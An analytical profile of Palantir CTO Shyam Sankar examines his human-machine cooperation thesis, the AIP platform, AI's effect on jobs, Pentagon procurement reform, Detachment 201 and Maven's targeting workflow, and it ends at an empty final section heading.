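# Shyam Sankar on military AI, American industry and warnings of AI catastrophe

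## Sankar's career and his case that AI should extend people's work

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American software company founded in 2003 that combines and analyses data for armies, government agencies and businesses. In interviews, essays and testimony to Congress, he argues that the United States should put AI into its armed forces quickly and change how it buys weapons. He also argues that AI makes workers more valuable, and that warnings of AI catastrophe come from an ideology and from commercial interest. He made the argument about workers first, in a 2012 talk, a decade before chatbots made it a political issue.

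Sankar earned a degree in electrical and computer engineering at Cornell and a master's in management science and engineering at Stanford. He told the Shawn Ryan Show (2025) that within two months of reaching Stanford in 2003 he had a full-time job at Xoom, a money-transfer startup with seed money from Peter Thiel, one of Palantir's founders. He joined Palantir in 2006 as its thirteenth employee. He later served as president and as chief operating officer, and the board moved him to the new post of chief technology officer on 29 January 2023, according to a regulatory filing (Palantir, 2023). He also holds a commission as a lieutenant colonel in the US Army Reserve.

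People in the industry associate Sankar mainly with the forward-deployed engineer, a Palantir engineer who works at the customer's site and builds the software around its daily problems. The Hudson Institute's *Shyam Sankar*, a biography from a think tank where he was a trustee, credits him with conceiving the role. He says the practice began because none of the early staff had worked in government or held a security clearance. They took a projector to Washington, showed analysts a program running on synthetic data, watched their reactions, rewrote the code overnight and returned the next day. He estimates that he gave about 300 demonstrations to win a single pilot project before one CIA analyst, on her own initiative, brought more than 200 colleagues to see the software.

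Work on site also changed Palantir's product. The company had assumed that its customers' data was already in order. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, he calls the discovery that it was "a complete mess" the company's founding trauma. His favourite example is the US Army, which in 2017 needed three weeks to work out how many tanks it had because it kept no common record of them.

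### The 2012 talk and what happened to chess

In his TEDGlobal talk *The rise of human-computer cooperation*, Sankar (2012) contrasted two ambitions for computing. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, represented the goal of building machines that think for themselves. J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist who strongly influenced the early internet, had proposed a "symbiosis" in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work that prepares for a decision. Sankar thought the field had spent fifty years on Minsky's idea and neglected Licklider's.

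His main example was a 2005 freestyle chess tournament, in which people could team up with computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary laptops won against a field that included grandmasters with strong machines, because the amateurs were better at directing their programs to explore particular positions in depth. Sankar generalized from this that the friction between person and machine matters more than the power of either, and that "minimizing friction turns out to be the decisive variable". He also argued that computers would continue to need people because fraudsters and terrorists change their methods on purpose, and software that learns from past patterns will miss new ones.

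The 2005 result was typical. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, note that human-machine teams, or "centaurs", consistently won the eight large freestyle events held between 2005 and 2008, although chess programs already outplayed the best humans. However, the teams' advantage over computers was smaller than their wins suggest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis made with a 2013 engine, compares 850 performances from those events with a similar number by computers playing alone in the same years. The freestyle teams filled 85 of the top 100 places for agreement with the engine's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of their errors.

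Then the engines improved. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any engine they like. He finished only two wins better than even, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Edwards (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong events now regularly finish without a win. A contributor to a Lichess forum thread, *ELO rating*, counted 126 draws and no decisive games in the next championship. A forum post is weak evidence, and these games are between human-machine teams, so they do not directly compare a team with an engine playing alone. But if skilled people still added much, some of them would be beating others. There is no good evidence that human-machine teams still outplay machines at the top level.

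Shoresh and Loewenstein started from the success of the early centaurs and asked how a team can tell which partner to trust in a given position, and whether that takes expertise in chess. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, an engine that learned chess only by playing itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. The pair played 1,000 games against a third engine, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points a game and Leela alone 0.35. The pair averaged 0.50 at best with a much stronger chess engine as manager, and 0.54 with a manager that began with no knowledge of chess and learned from results alone which partner to trust in each position.

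So far this supports Sankar, since skill at combining the partners mattered more than expertise in the subject. But the gain shrank when the experimenters swapped in stronger versions of Leela, and in the two most unequal pairings neither manager benefited from the weaker partner. Only an idealised selector, which could simulate the opponent's replies, still found the few positions where Maia's move was better. Both partners were programs, so the experiment didn't test what a human player learns by questioning an engine.

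In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) distinguish augmentation from synergy, which the 2012 talk does not. Augmentation is how much better a person and machine perform together than the person does alone. Synergy is how much better they perform together than the better of the two does alone. Augmentation can be large even when synergy is negative. A 2024 meta-analysis that they cite found a milder version of this pattern, in which machines helped people on average but the combination did not on average beat the better of the two. Once the machine is far ahead on a given decision, a person who intervenes is more likely to worsen its choice than improve it. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that the person can still contribute at a higher level, by setting objectives, choosing and configuring tools, and handling exceptions.

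Sankar's law therefore holds only as long as the partners are close enough in strength for their differences to be useful. His other scientific example, Foldit, has dated in the same way. It was an online game whose amateur players beat supercomputers at half of a set of protein-folding puzzles and tied on another 30 percent, but from 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein structures at scale without players. His argument is stronger for organisations. A chess position contains everything relevant to the next move, but a database never fully captures a hospital ward or a supply chain, and the people who work there often know what is missing.

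### How AIP divides the work

Palantir applied the idea in its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) in 2023, which connects language models to an organisation's data and permitted actions. AIP connects them through what Palantir calls the ontology, a structured model of the organisation's objects, data, actions and permissions.

A pump manufacturer learns that a shipment of valves will arrive nine days late. Its engineers have already mapped the order book, warehouse system and production schedule into the ontology, which represents shipments, valves, work orders and plants as linked objects. They have also defined actions such as "transfer stock", which requires a part number, quantity, origin and destination, and which only certain planners may carry out.

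A planner asks the software which customers this delay will affect. The software gives the language model access only to the records that the planner may see. The model looks up the work orders that need the valves and calls an ordinary scheduling program to calculate the delays, which is safer than doing the arithmetic itself. It then drafts a proposal to move 200 valves from the southern plant to the northern one. The software checks that the stock exists and that the planner has the authority to move it. Before anything changes in the warehouse, the planner sees the proposal and its expected effects. She may know something that isn't in the database, for instance that the southern plant has promised those valves to a customer by telephone. She can approve, edit or reject the proposal. If she approves it, the software enters the transfer in the warehouse system and records the decision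 and the information behind it.

Describing the same loop to Stratechery, Sankar said the software generates perhaps ten possible decisions and plays out the consequences of each. A human operator selects one, and the choice goes back into the underlying systems. His colleague Ted Mabrey added that each recorded decision becomes training material for the next.

This is Licklider's division of labour with a permission system added, and it explains why Sankar places the value in deployment. Almost nothing in the valve example depends on which company trained the model. Most of the effort went into the mapping, the rules and the link back to the warehouse. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar on enterprise AI autonomy, defense reformation* (TBPN Digest, 2025) is a machine-made summary of an interview, so it is only a rough guide to his words. It has him arguing that models have become a commodity, since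 open models had caught up with closed ones on benchmarks, running costs had plummeted, and Palantir used several models side by side. By October 2026 he had qualified part of that, telling Stratechery that Chinese laboratories were behind the frontier for now, according to *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). His argument still holds, because it requires only a few rival suppliers of roughly equal quality and software that lets a customer switch between them. It is also the argument one would expect from a company that sells the switching software and no frontier model. If models learn to do the mapping themselves, the model may turn out to be the scarce part.

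AIP customers can choose whether an agent's action waits for a person's approval or runs at once. Sankar does not treat approval of every step as the goal. In the same 2025 summary, autonomy in the enterprise is the central business problem, and the valuable tools are those that deploy agents safely at scale. In 2012, by contrast, he told his audience to design the human into the process. The two positions are compatible if people move up to setting goals and limits, as the chess players did. Yet Palantir's own work could weaken the case for keeping people involved. The planner was needed in the loop because she knew about a telephone call, and data integration is meant to put such information in the database.

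### The promise to workers

In early 2026 Sankar made the argument to a general audience in an op-ed for Fox News. He opens by claiming that Americans "are being lied to" about AI by both prophets of doom and utopians. He writes that both groups forget that people decide what happens, and that "people will use AI to cut jobs or create them." He dismisses the job-loss story as a ploy to attract investors and attention, and says that AI in companies can make the American worker fifty times as productive.

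Sankar relies mainly on two examples. Manufacturers that supply the shipbuilding industry used AI to open a third shift, and an intensive-care nurse learned to use it so that she could spend more time at the bedside. In an accompanying interview with Fox News, he went further and predicted that industrial firms would save on wasted effort and hire more people for productive work, "so net, you have job creation".

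Sankar makes a serious economic argument for automation. By his figures, manufacturing productivity grows by 6 percent a year in China and 0.4 percent in the United States. If that gap persists, American factories will lose orders and their workers will lose jobs even without AI, so refusing to automate would not protect them. He also wants workers to share the proceeds through pay and equity. He blames policy, not technology, for breaking the link between productivity and wages in the 1970s, but he names no policy in the op-ed that would restore it, which leaves the decision to employers.

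But a firm whose workers become fifty times as productive keeps them all only if it produces fifty times as much, or turns the gain into better service or shorter hours. Sankar's two cases both involved unmet demand. The supplier presumably had more orders than two shifts could fill, and patients wanted more of a nurse's time. His 2012 talk contains another example. After the Haiti earthquake of 2010, software that merged maps and relief data cut the job of finding which camps would flood from three months' work for 40 people to 40 hours for three, or from something like 20,000 hours of labour to 120. Nobody objected, because Haiti did not have 40 specialists to spare. An insurance company that already employed 40 people to do comparable work would have to decide whether to keep them all.

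In the October 2026 interview, Sankar said that almost all the customers he had seen use AI mainly to cut staff and costs had failed to do even that, while those who succeed want to win their markets. This is plausible, and he has seen more corporate AI projects than most economists. But he gave no count of customers and no definition of failure, and everyone in his sample had bought software from Palantir. Even if the pattern is real, it does not show how AI affects total employment. A firm that uses AI to win its market may hire while the rivals it beats, which his account leaves out, lay people off.

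Labour economists look at whole workforces instead, and their findings are mixed. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen began with a 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI can do and compared young workers in the more and less exposed ones, controlling for changes that affected each employer as a whole. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks rather than assist people. Their August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap for young workers in the most exposed occupations at 19 percent. Sankar can fairly cite that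 title, since a gap of this kind among beginners is not mass unemployment.

The Banque de France reported something similar in October 2026. It found that since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It found no discernible fall in total employment. Neither result proves that AI is the cause, because exposed occupations such as programming were also affected by a hiring boom and rising interest rates in those years.

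Sankar's stories and these figures can both be true. His nurse is valuable because of clinical judgment "honed over years at the bedside", in the op-ed's words, and the Stanford data also show experienced people keeping their jobs. The harm falls on people who have not yet gained that experience. A tool that lets a senior analyst do the work of three juniors extends her work as he promises, but the case study leaves out the juniors who were never hired. The op-ed's proposal to train every worker in AI does not help much if people cannot get a first job.

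His promise also covers some workers more than others, though "AI is a tool for the American worker, not his replacement" sounds as if it applies to everyone. The op-ed calls every layer of process between frontline workers and their jobs "deadweight to be destroyed", but people work in those layers. In December 2024 the trade publication Defense One reported an interview in which he favoured technology that would replace some of the Pentagon's staff. These views are consistent if one reads him as defending factory and hospital workers rather than office workers, but office work is the most exposed to AI.

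Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has been blunter. In August 2025 he told CNBC that he wanted to multiply the company's revenue by ten while cutting its staff from about 4,100 to 3,600, which would raise revenue per employee more than elevenfold. Palantir would be winning its market, as Sankar recommends, with about 500 fewer people. Earlier that year Karp had warned that AI could bring deep social upheavals that elites were ignoring.

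## How Sankar would change the way the Pentagon buys weapons

On 31 October 2024, the anniversary of Martin Luther's protest against the Catholic Church, Sankar published 18 theses on military procurement under the title *The Defense Reformation*. Three months later, he gave senators the full text and summarized its argument in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Sankar, 2025). He argued that the Pentagon is the only customer for most major weapons, that it is a bad one, and that it has driven away the companies that could have served it best.

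### The Last Supper

Sankar dates the trouble to a 1993 dinner at the Pentagon, known in the industry as the Last Supper. The Soviet Union had collapsed and Washington was cutting the defence budget, so Les Aspin, the defence secretary, invited the heads of the major contractors. His deputy, William Perry, told them he expected some companies to go out of business. By Sankar's count, the number of prime contractors, which hold a main weapons contract with the government and manage the subcontractors, has since fallen from 51 to five. In *The War Over Defense Tech*, the historian Susannah Glickman (2025) describes how Norman Augustine of Martin Marietta merged his company with Lockheed and absorbed others with the help of government subsidies. Lockheed Martin closed a quarter of its plants and laid off 100,000 workers.

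Sankar thinks the loss of competitors mattered less than the shift to defence specialists. He writes that specialists received only 6 percent of defence spending before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86 percent now. In the earlier period, Chrysler made cars and missiles, Ford made satellites, and General Mills, the cereal company, made artillery and guidance systems. He calls the shift the Great Schism and believes it cut the armed forces off from the falling prices and constant improvement of civilian industry.

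The figures come from an analysis by Martin Bollinger and cover only the budget for major weapon systems, which leaves out much of what the Pentagon buys. Bollinger sorts companies into specialists, aerospace and defence companies, and commercial companies that serve many markets. Sankar gets his 94 percent figure for "dual-purpose" firms by combining the last two groups, so commercial companies such as cereal makers were a smaller part of the old system than his examples suggest.

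The consolidation had begun before the dinner. Glickman finds that ten of the top sixty defence firms bought another firm or sold themselves between 1985 and 1988. Corporate raiders had left several contractors deep in debt, and companies such as General Electric were cutting back their defence work to please investors.

### Why a single buyer gets poor weapons

Sankar's own explanation is monopsony, a market with only one buyer. A company that designs a fighter jet can sell it only to the Pentagon or, with Washington's permission, to an ally. The Pentagon can therefore dictate the design in advance and impose its own accounting rules. It often pays on a cost-plus basis, which covers the contractor's expenses and adds a profit, so the contractor gains little by finishing early. Companies with good civilian customers dislike these terms and leave, as Ball did when it sold its aerospace business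 and kept making drinks cans. The firms that stay master the Pentagon's procedures and lose the ability to sell to anyone else. In Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change*, Sankar tells the Pentagon to stop blaming the contractors because, as the sole buyer, it is responsible for the state of the industry.

Monopsony explains a lot, but it can't be the whole cause. A textbook monopsonist pays too little, while Sankar complains that the Pentagon pays too much. Since the mergers, it has often faced only one or two sellers, who know it can't do without them. The Pentagon was also the only buyer of missiles around 1960, when Chrysler was building them, but orders then were large, the services competed with one another for missions, and all of them were racing the Soviet Union. Sankar partly accepts that these conditions mattered, since he says the decline began once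 the country had no serious rival. His main remedy also relies on competition within the Pentagon, which would have several rival buyers.

### Rival programmes, fixed prices and longer careers

In his theses, Sankar proposes changes to who buys weapons, how contracts work, how money moves and how long people stay in their jobs. His most radical proposal is to have the Army, Navy and Air Force compete. Each service now has a near-monopoly on equipping its own forces, so a unit that dislikes a product can't turn to another service for an alternative. Sankar would fund overlapping programmes and let units adopt whichever works.

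One of his examples, in Hudson Institute's *Mobilize* (2026), is the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile. Engineers at a Navy test station in the Californian desert developed it in the early 1950s with little official support, while the Air Force worked on its own missile, the Falcon. A single office in charge of air-to-air missiles would have had good reason to close the Navy project as a duplicate. Because the Navy controlled its own money, the engineers could finish the Sidewinder and pilots could compare it with the Falcon, and the Air Force eventually bought it.

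Sankar also told Defense One that the Navy once ran four competing programmes for submarine-launched missiles, and that an analysis, apparently by the Congressional Budget Office, found this cheaper and faster. This example is harder to check because he named neither the programmes nor the analysis.

Competing prototypes are fairly cheap, but separate fleets for each service are expensive, because each needs its own spare parts, training and repair crews. The F-35 was supposed to avoid that duplication. Boeing and Lockheed built competing prototypes, but after 2001 there was one aircraft for three services, at a cost that Sankar puts at $2 trillion. He defends duplication against the charge of waste as a form of insurance, since nothing costs more than losing a war. That is a good argument for a second missile programme, but it would justify a fifth just as easily, and he offers no rule for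 when to stop.

He would also give money to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces in war but depend on the services for most of their equipment. He thinks even 5 percent of the budget would make the services respond, because a commander in the Pacific could buy elsewhere when a programme fell short. Commanders would probably favour equipment they could use at once, so the services would still have to handle submarines and bombers that take decades to develop.

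Sankar thinks cost-plus contracts may suit an aircraft carrier but are wrong for 95 percent of purchases. He wants companies to risk their own money on research and prove themselves in civilian markets. His model is SpaceX, which he says spent $400 million developing a rocket that NASA had estimated would cost $4 billion. But SpaceX could also sell that rocket to satellite companies, while a torpedo has no civilian buyers to share its cost. He also predicts that SpaceX's Starship will reach orbit for $10 to $20 a kilogram.

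Fixed-price contracts can also fail. NASA bought Boeing's troubled Starliner spacecraft under one. Sankar cites Starliner as proof that the primes can't compete, but Boeing depends less on defence than any other prime in his chart. NASA had also hired SpaceX to do the same job, and when Starliner returned without its astronauts, they came home in a SpaceX capsule. The episode is stronger evidence for funding competing suppliers than for fixed prices.

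The Pentagon takes about two years to plan a budget for a new project. Sankar wants officials to be able to move money within two months. He backs a congressional commission's proposal to fund a purpose, such as defence against drones, instead of a named programme. An official could then drop a failing product without going back to Congress. Congress would know less in advance about what it was paying for. Sankar accepts that Congress has a real oversight job, but he doesn't say how it should keep control.

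He would also keep good officers in place for much longer. Most rotate every two or three years, which he considers too short to learn anything beyond platitudes. Admiral Hyman Rickover directed the Navy's reactor programme for over thirty years. Rickover built the submarines, operated them and enforced safety standards he had helped to write, and he sometimes had to send himself letters to request things. Sankar wants more programmes to unite the people who set requirements with those who deliver the product. This worked under Rickover, but it removes an independent check, and keeping officers in place for decades will also protect some who are wrong.

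### *Mobilize* and the eight days of weapons

In March 2026 Sankar launched *Mobilize*, a book he wrote with Madeline Hart, a strategist at Palantir. It makes much of the same argument through the lives of people he calls heretics. Andrew Higgins, whose landing craft carried Allied troops ashore on D-Day, spent years fighting the Navy's Bureau of Ships. A more recent one is Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the Pentagon's AI project Maven. According to TBPN Digest's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar launches 'Mobilize'* (2026), another machine-made summary, opponents in the services filed complaints against Cukor and claimed he was housing Iranians in his basement, though his house had no basement.

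The book also corrects the history in the theses. *Wake-Up Call for a Sleeping Giant*, a favourable review in the Washington Free Beacon, notes that the book traces the Pentagon's problems back to the years between the world wars and blames the central planning that Robert McNamara introduced as defence secretary in the 1960s. This account is more convincing than one that begins in 1993. It also means that procurement was already going wrong when Chrysler and General Mills were still in the defence business.

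Stories about heretics have a weakness, because people rarely write books about the stubborn officers whose ideas failed. Sankar accepts this. He told the Hudson audience that a person becomes a hero only after the idea has worked, and that his reforms should produce more failures as well as more triumphs. The United States built 154 different airframes in the Second World War without knowing which would matter most, and he guesses that ten of them decided the outcome.

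That example helped change his mind about the Pentagon's budget. He used to say the Pentagon needed no more money, and perhaps less. He now supports a budget of about $1.5 trillion, arguing that the country must overinvest before it can find out what works.

*Mobilize* gives more weight to mass production than to any single weapon. In *Palantir CTO warns US has only 'eight days of weapons'* (Bacall, Lanum and Cuebas-Fantauzzi, 2026), Sankar recalls that Germany built more sophisticated weapons than America but far fewer of them, and says "now we look like the Germans." He argues that enemies fear factories more than stockpiles. He also thinks companies improve a product mainly by making it, so a country that sends its production abroad will eventually lose its inventors too.

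His most repeated figure is that the United States has eight days of weapons for a war with China and needs 800. At Hudson he attributed the eight to what "people estimate". It probably comes from an estimate for antiship missiles. Introducing an interview with Sankar in *The Business of American Military Deterrence*, Jenkins writes that the American supply of these missiles would run out on day eight of a war over Taiwan. Other estimates are similar. Fortune (2025) reports that the head of the defence software company Govini told a conference some munitions could run out in seven days. Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* expects critical precision weapons to last no longer than the first weeks of combat, though exact stocks are secret. The eight-day figure is therefore fair for certain missiles but misleading when applied to the whole arsenal.

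Sankar has not explained how he arrived at 800 days, which is simply a hundred times eight. The figure makes little sense for antiship missiles, because at that rate of fire China would run out of ships long before then. It is more reasonable as a rough measure of how long a country must hold out while its factories catch up. *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts production times for some critical missiles at three to four years. But 800 days' supply is a very large stockpile, and Sankar had called stockpiles "irrelevant" in the theses. He now wants both the stockpile and the means to replace it, which is the better position, since a country enters a war with only the weapons it already has.

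The United States does have a shortage of munitions. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* examined American stocks of seven important munitions after 39 days of the air and missile campaign against Iran in 2026. American forces may have used more than half of the pre-war stock of four of them, and restoring all seven stocks to their pre-war levels will take one to four years.

### Supporters and critics

The theses appealed to people who had complained about procurement for years. In *Nailing your Theses to the Pentagon Metro's Door*, the naval commentator who writes as CDR Salamander recognised ideas he had been promoting for two decades. He rejected only the thesis that production matters more than stockpiles. His favourite was the one on competition between the services, but he and Sankar disagree about the Goldwater-Nichols Act, the 1986 law that strengthened joint command. Salamander would repeal it,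 while Sankar thinks it did not go far enough.

The best reason to take Sankar's diagnosis seriously is that people who do not sell software to the Army agree with it. In Australia, Shoebridge (2024) acknowledged in *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover* that Palantir has a stake in the outcome, but noted that his own research group had reached similar conclusions from a very different position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo*, published in August 2026, also calls for far-reaching reforms so that the Pentagon can buy cheap drones and sensors in large numbers.

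Glickman accepts much of the diagnosis too. She agrees that defence monopolies have stifled competition, spent too much on shareholders and let costs run out of control, but she disputes Sankar's history and his remedy. Sankar credits American victory in the Second World War to founders such as Jack Northrop and Henry Kaiser, while she credits the state. The war effort took 57 percent of national income, and a government corporation built about 30 percent of the plant capacity needed for mobilisation. The War Production Board forced whiskey makers to switch 60 percent of their output to industrial alcohol. Cost-plus contracts, which Sankar blames for slowness, date from the First World War. After 1945 the Pentagon paid for much of the research behind the computer industry. It also created demand for the industry's chips, and from 1963 did so by requiring microelectronics in proposals.

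In her account, industry declined because deregulated finance pushed companies toward quick returns, and firms backed by venture capital face even more of that pressure. She cites the scholar Elke Schwarz, who argues that venture capitalists' main product is financial growth and that war is the fastest way to get it. In 2023 a representative of one fund told investors that a conflict in the Pacific would increase the value of its holdings tenfold overnight.

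Glickman also doubts that the new companies' products are better. Ukrainian troops tended to prefer cheap Chinese and home-made drones to American ones that Russian jamming could disable. The Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but the first deliveries were in the hundreds. A 2025 Army memo called the weapons startup Anduril's prototype battlefield network a "very high risk" because the Army could not control who saw what.

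Her most serious charge against Palantir is lock-in. The company keeps its code closed, and an agency that organises its data around the software will find it expensive to leave. She quotes a former Army officer, Eric Robinson, who said that in the 2010s Palantir recoded incoming data so that users could not export it. She also accuses the defence-tech companies of praising industrial policy while supporting an administration that cuts research, weakens the civil service and attacks the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American semiconductor factories.

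Glickman is right about the war years, when Pontiac, which Sankar praises for speeding up the production of anti-aircraft guns, was working in a planned economy with one dominant buyer. But the planners gave the job to a carmaker, so the example also supports Sankar's point about dual-purpose companies. The failures in Ukraine show that the newcomers are unproven, but not that the old contractors would do better. Sankar expects many products to fail and asks only that the buyer be free to drop them.

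Lock-in would take away that freedom. In the theses he dismisses the worry that companies might switch off their products in wartime, saying that ordinary contracts can guarantee continued service. He adds that only the older makers of weapons platforms have tried to own the government's data, and asks why nobody in business has this concern. But many companies do worry about depending on a software supplier. A contract can oblige Palantir to hand over an agency's data, but an agency that switched suppliers would still have to pay to rebuild the ontology, which takes most of the work, and to retrain everyone who uses it.

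### What has become policy

Defense One noted that congressional commissions had often studied the problems Sankar describes, so it is hard to say which reforms he brought about. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to buy software through faster procedures. In April President Trump signed orders to speed up procurement and ease arms exports, and in September the Army announced Fuze, a programme that uses methods from venture capital.

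The Pentagon also abolished its joint system for approving requirements, known as JCIDS, and gave more power to officials who each manage a group of related programmes. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 wrote parts of this into law. Speaking at Hudson, Sankar welcomed the changes but said none was complete. The changes go furthest on requirements and commercial buying, and do much less to advance his central idea of rival buyers inside the government.

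Glickman reports that Hegseth ordered major cuts at the office that tests and evaluates weapons. The cuts work against Sankar's plan, because the Pentagon needs more independent testing if it is to try more products and abandon the bad ones.

### Detachment 201 and Palantir's contracts

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in Sankar and three other technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels. The others were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, is named after the code a web server returns when it has created something new. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers who will help the Army adopt technology quickly through "targeted projects". The Next Web reported that three more executives joined in June 2026.

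Critics object that these officers advise a customer of companies they work for or own shares in. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com report, found that the four would not recuse themselves from their companies' dealings with the Defense Department and that the Army had not explained exactly what they would do. On 1 July 2025 a watchdog group asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate possible breaches of conflict-of-interest law, according to Ithildin's *Detachment 201*, an anonymous online dossier. The dossier also values Sankar's Palantir shares at more than $200 million.

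When it announced the unit, the Army said the men would not work on projects involving their employers. This would keep Sankar away from Palantir contracts, but general advice on how the Army should buy software can also help Palantir. Sankar has explained his decision as a matter of duty. In an article quoted in ScheerPost's *US Army Appoints Palantir, Meta, OpenAI Execs As Lt. Colonels* (2025), he presented the unit as a way for business leaders to serve the country with their technical skills. At Hudson he said he was grateful to the country that took in his family after they fled violence in Nigeria. There is no reason to doubt him, but the objection concerns his position and would hold whatever his motives.

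He has a large stake in the outcome. About seven weeks after the ceremony, the Army signed an agreement that allows it to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir software and services over ten years. A separate contract for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding and choosing targets, had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion by then. Several of the theses would also help Palantir directly. One is that the government must stop building what it can buy, which was the basis of the lawsuit Palantir brought against the Army in 2016 and won. Another is that the government should grant access to classified networks faster. Palantir says it has waited twenty years for this access. The $10 billion agreement fits his first thesis poorly, because it encourages the Army to buy more of its software from one supplier.

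## Military AI, competition with China and human judgment

New ships and factories take years to build. Sankar thinks software can restore part of America's military advantage sooner, because it helps existing forces find targets and act before an enemy can respond. He made this case to Douthat in *What Palantir Sees*, an October 2025 New York Times interview, where he said the side that decides faster will win a war, or have "maximal deterrence" if there is no war.

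Sankar believes the United States has lost deterrence, the ability to prevent an attack by convincing an adversary that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses. As evidence he cites Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, China's militarisation of the Spratly Islands in 2015, Iran's progress towards a nuclear bomb and the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. He made the same claim in March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026). He dates China's challenge to the Gulf War of 1991, when American forces quickly overran what he calls the fourth-largest army in the world. By his account, the Chinese have since been working out how to counter American strengths in space and at sea. He does not say that America is already behind. He told Douthat that software and AI alone will not win a war, because the country must also be able to build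 weapons in large numbers.

His list shows that adversaries took risks, but not that slow decisions encouraged them to do so. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine in 2014, so Russia had little reason to fear an American attack, however fast American staff could plan one. Speed would matter more in a war over Taiwan, where the defenders would have to find and hit many ships within days.

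Critics of the race with China argue that it could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which weapons that one country buys for defence look to its rival like preparation for an attack, so the rival arms too. Sankar answers that weakness invites aggression. He told Douthat that "peace comes from deterrence" and that the technology is meant to discourage the next fight. Who is right depends partly on whether Beijing is looking for an opportunity to attack or is afraid of being attacked, and both may be true.

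The risk of war also depends on the weapon. Factories that can replace lost missiles make a long war less attractive to an enemy, and they give neither side a reason to shoot first. But the ability to hit a thousand targets in a day rewards the side that shoots first, and the largest demonstration of that speed so far came in a war that the United States and Israel began. Sankar argues for both, but expanding production is safer than speeding up targeting.

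### China and the case against a pause

The same reasoning leads Palantir to oppose a pause in AI development. An American pause would bind only Americans, and their adversaries would use the time to catch up. Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said in September 2026 that he would support a pause if there were no adversaries. This argument counts against a unilateral pause but not against an agreement that China also kept and that each side could check, although nobody has shown how to verify one.

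The American lead is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Constantin reports that Sankar expects Chinese laboratories to stop releasing their weights once they feel they have reached the frontier. On these figures, the United States could lose its lead if it alone paused for a year.

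Two of Sankar's other views weaken this argument. He told Douthat that the Chinese company DeepSeek would not exist if it had not copied OpenAI's model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If Chinese laboratories depend that heavily on American models, an American pause would slow them too. He is also "super skeptical" that the race leads to a superintelligence that would decide a war, so a few months' delay at the frontier should worry him less than it worries people who expect such a system.

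Sankar fears that China will be better at putting AI to use. Benchmark scores cannot show which country will do this better, because an army with a slightly weaker model and better-connected data could still make faster decisions. A pause in training new models would not stop the Pentagon from deploying the ones it has.

### How Maven takes a target from detection to strike

Palantir's main answer to the problem of speed is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 under pressure from employees, and Palantir took over the work.

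The kill chain is the military's term for the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. Sankar explained it to Douthat with the example of a Houthi missile threatening an American destroyer. A satellite or ground sensor detects a possible launcher. Image-recognition software can mark the object, and Maven places it on a shared map with radar signals, drone pictures and intercepted communications. Analysts compare the sources to make sure it is a launcher and not a decoy. Officers decide whether destroying it is worth a $2 million missile, and a military lawyer has to confirm it is a legal target.

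Maven then works out which unit is best placed to strike, with what weapon and by what route. A commander picks an option, and the order goes to the unit through the same software. After the strike, a drone or satellite views the site again, and the software helps staff judge whether the launcher is gone. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this.

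Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the military plans a war. Intelligence staff first build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. Specialists match the targets with weapons, lawyers advise the commander, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the daily orders. Maven shortens several of these stages.

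Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024, and accounts of its role differ. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps the other parts work together and does not recommend targets directly. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list, for example, radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. In both accounts an officer makes the decision, but when the officer works down a ranked list, the software's ranking determines what the officer looks at first.

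### What the speed figures imply

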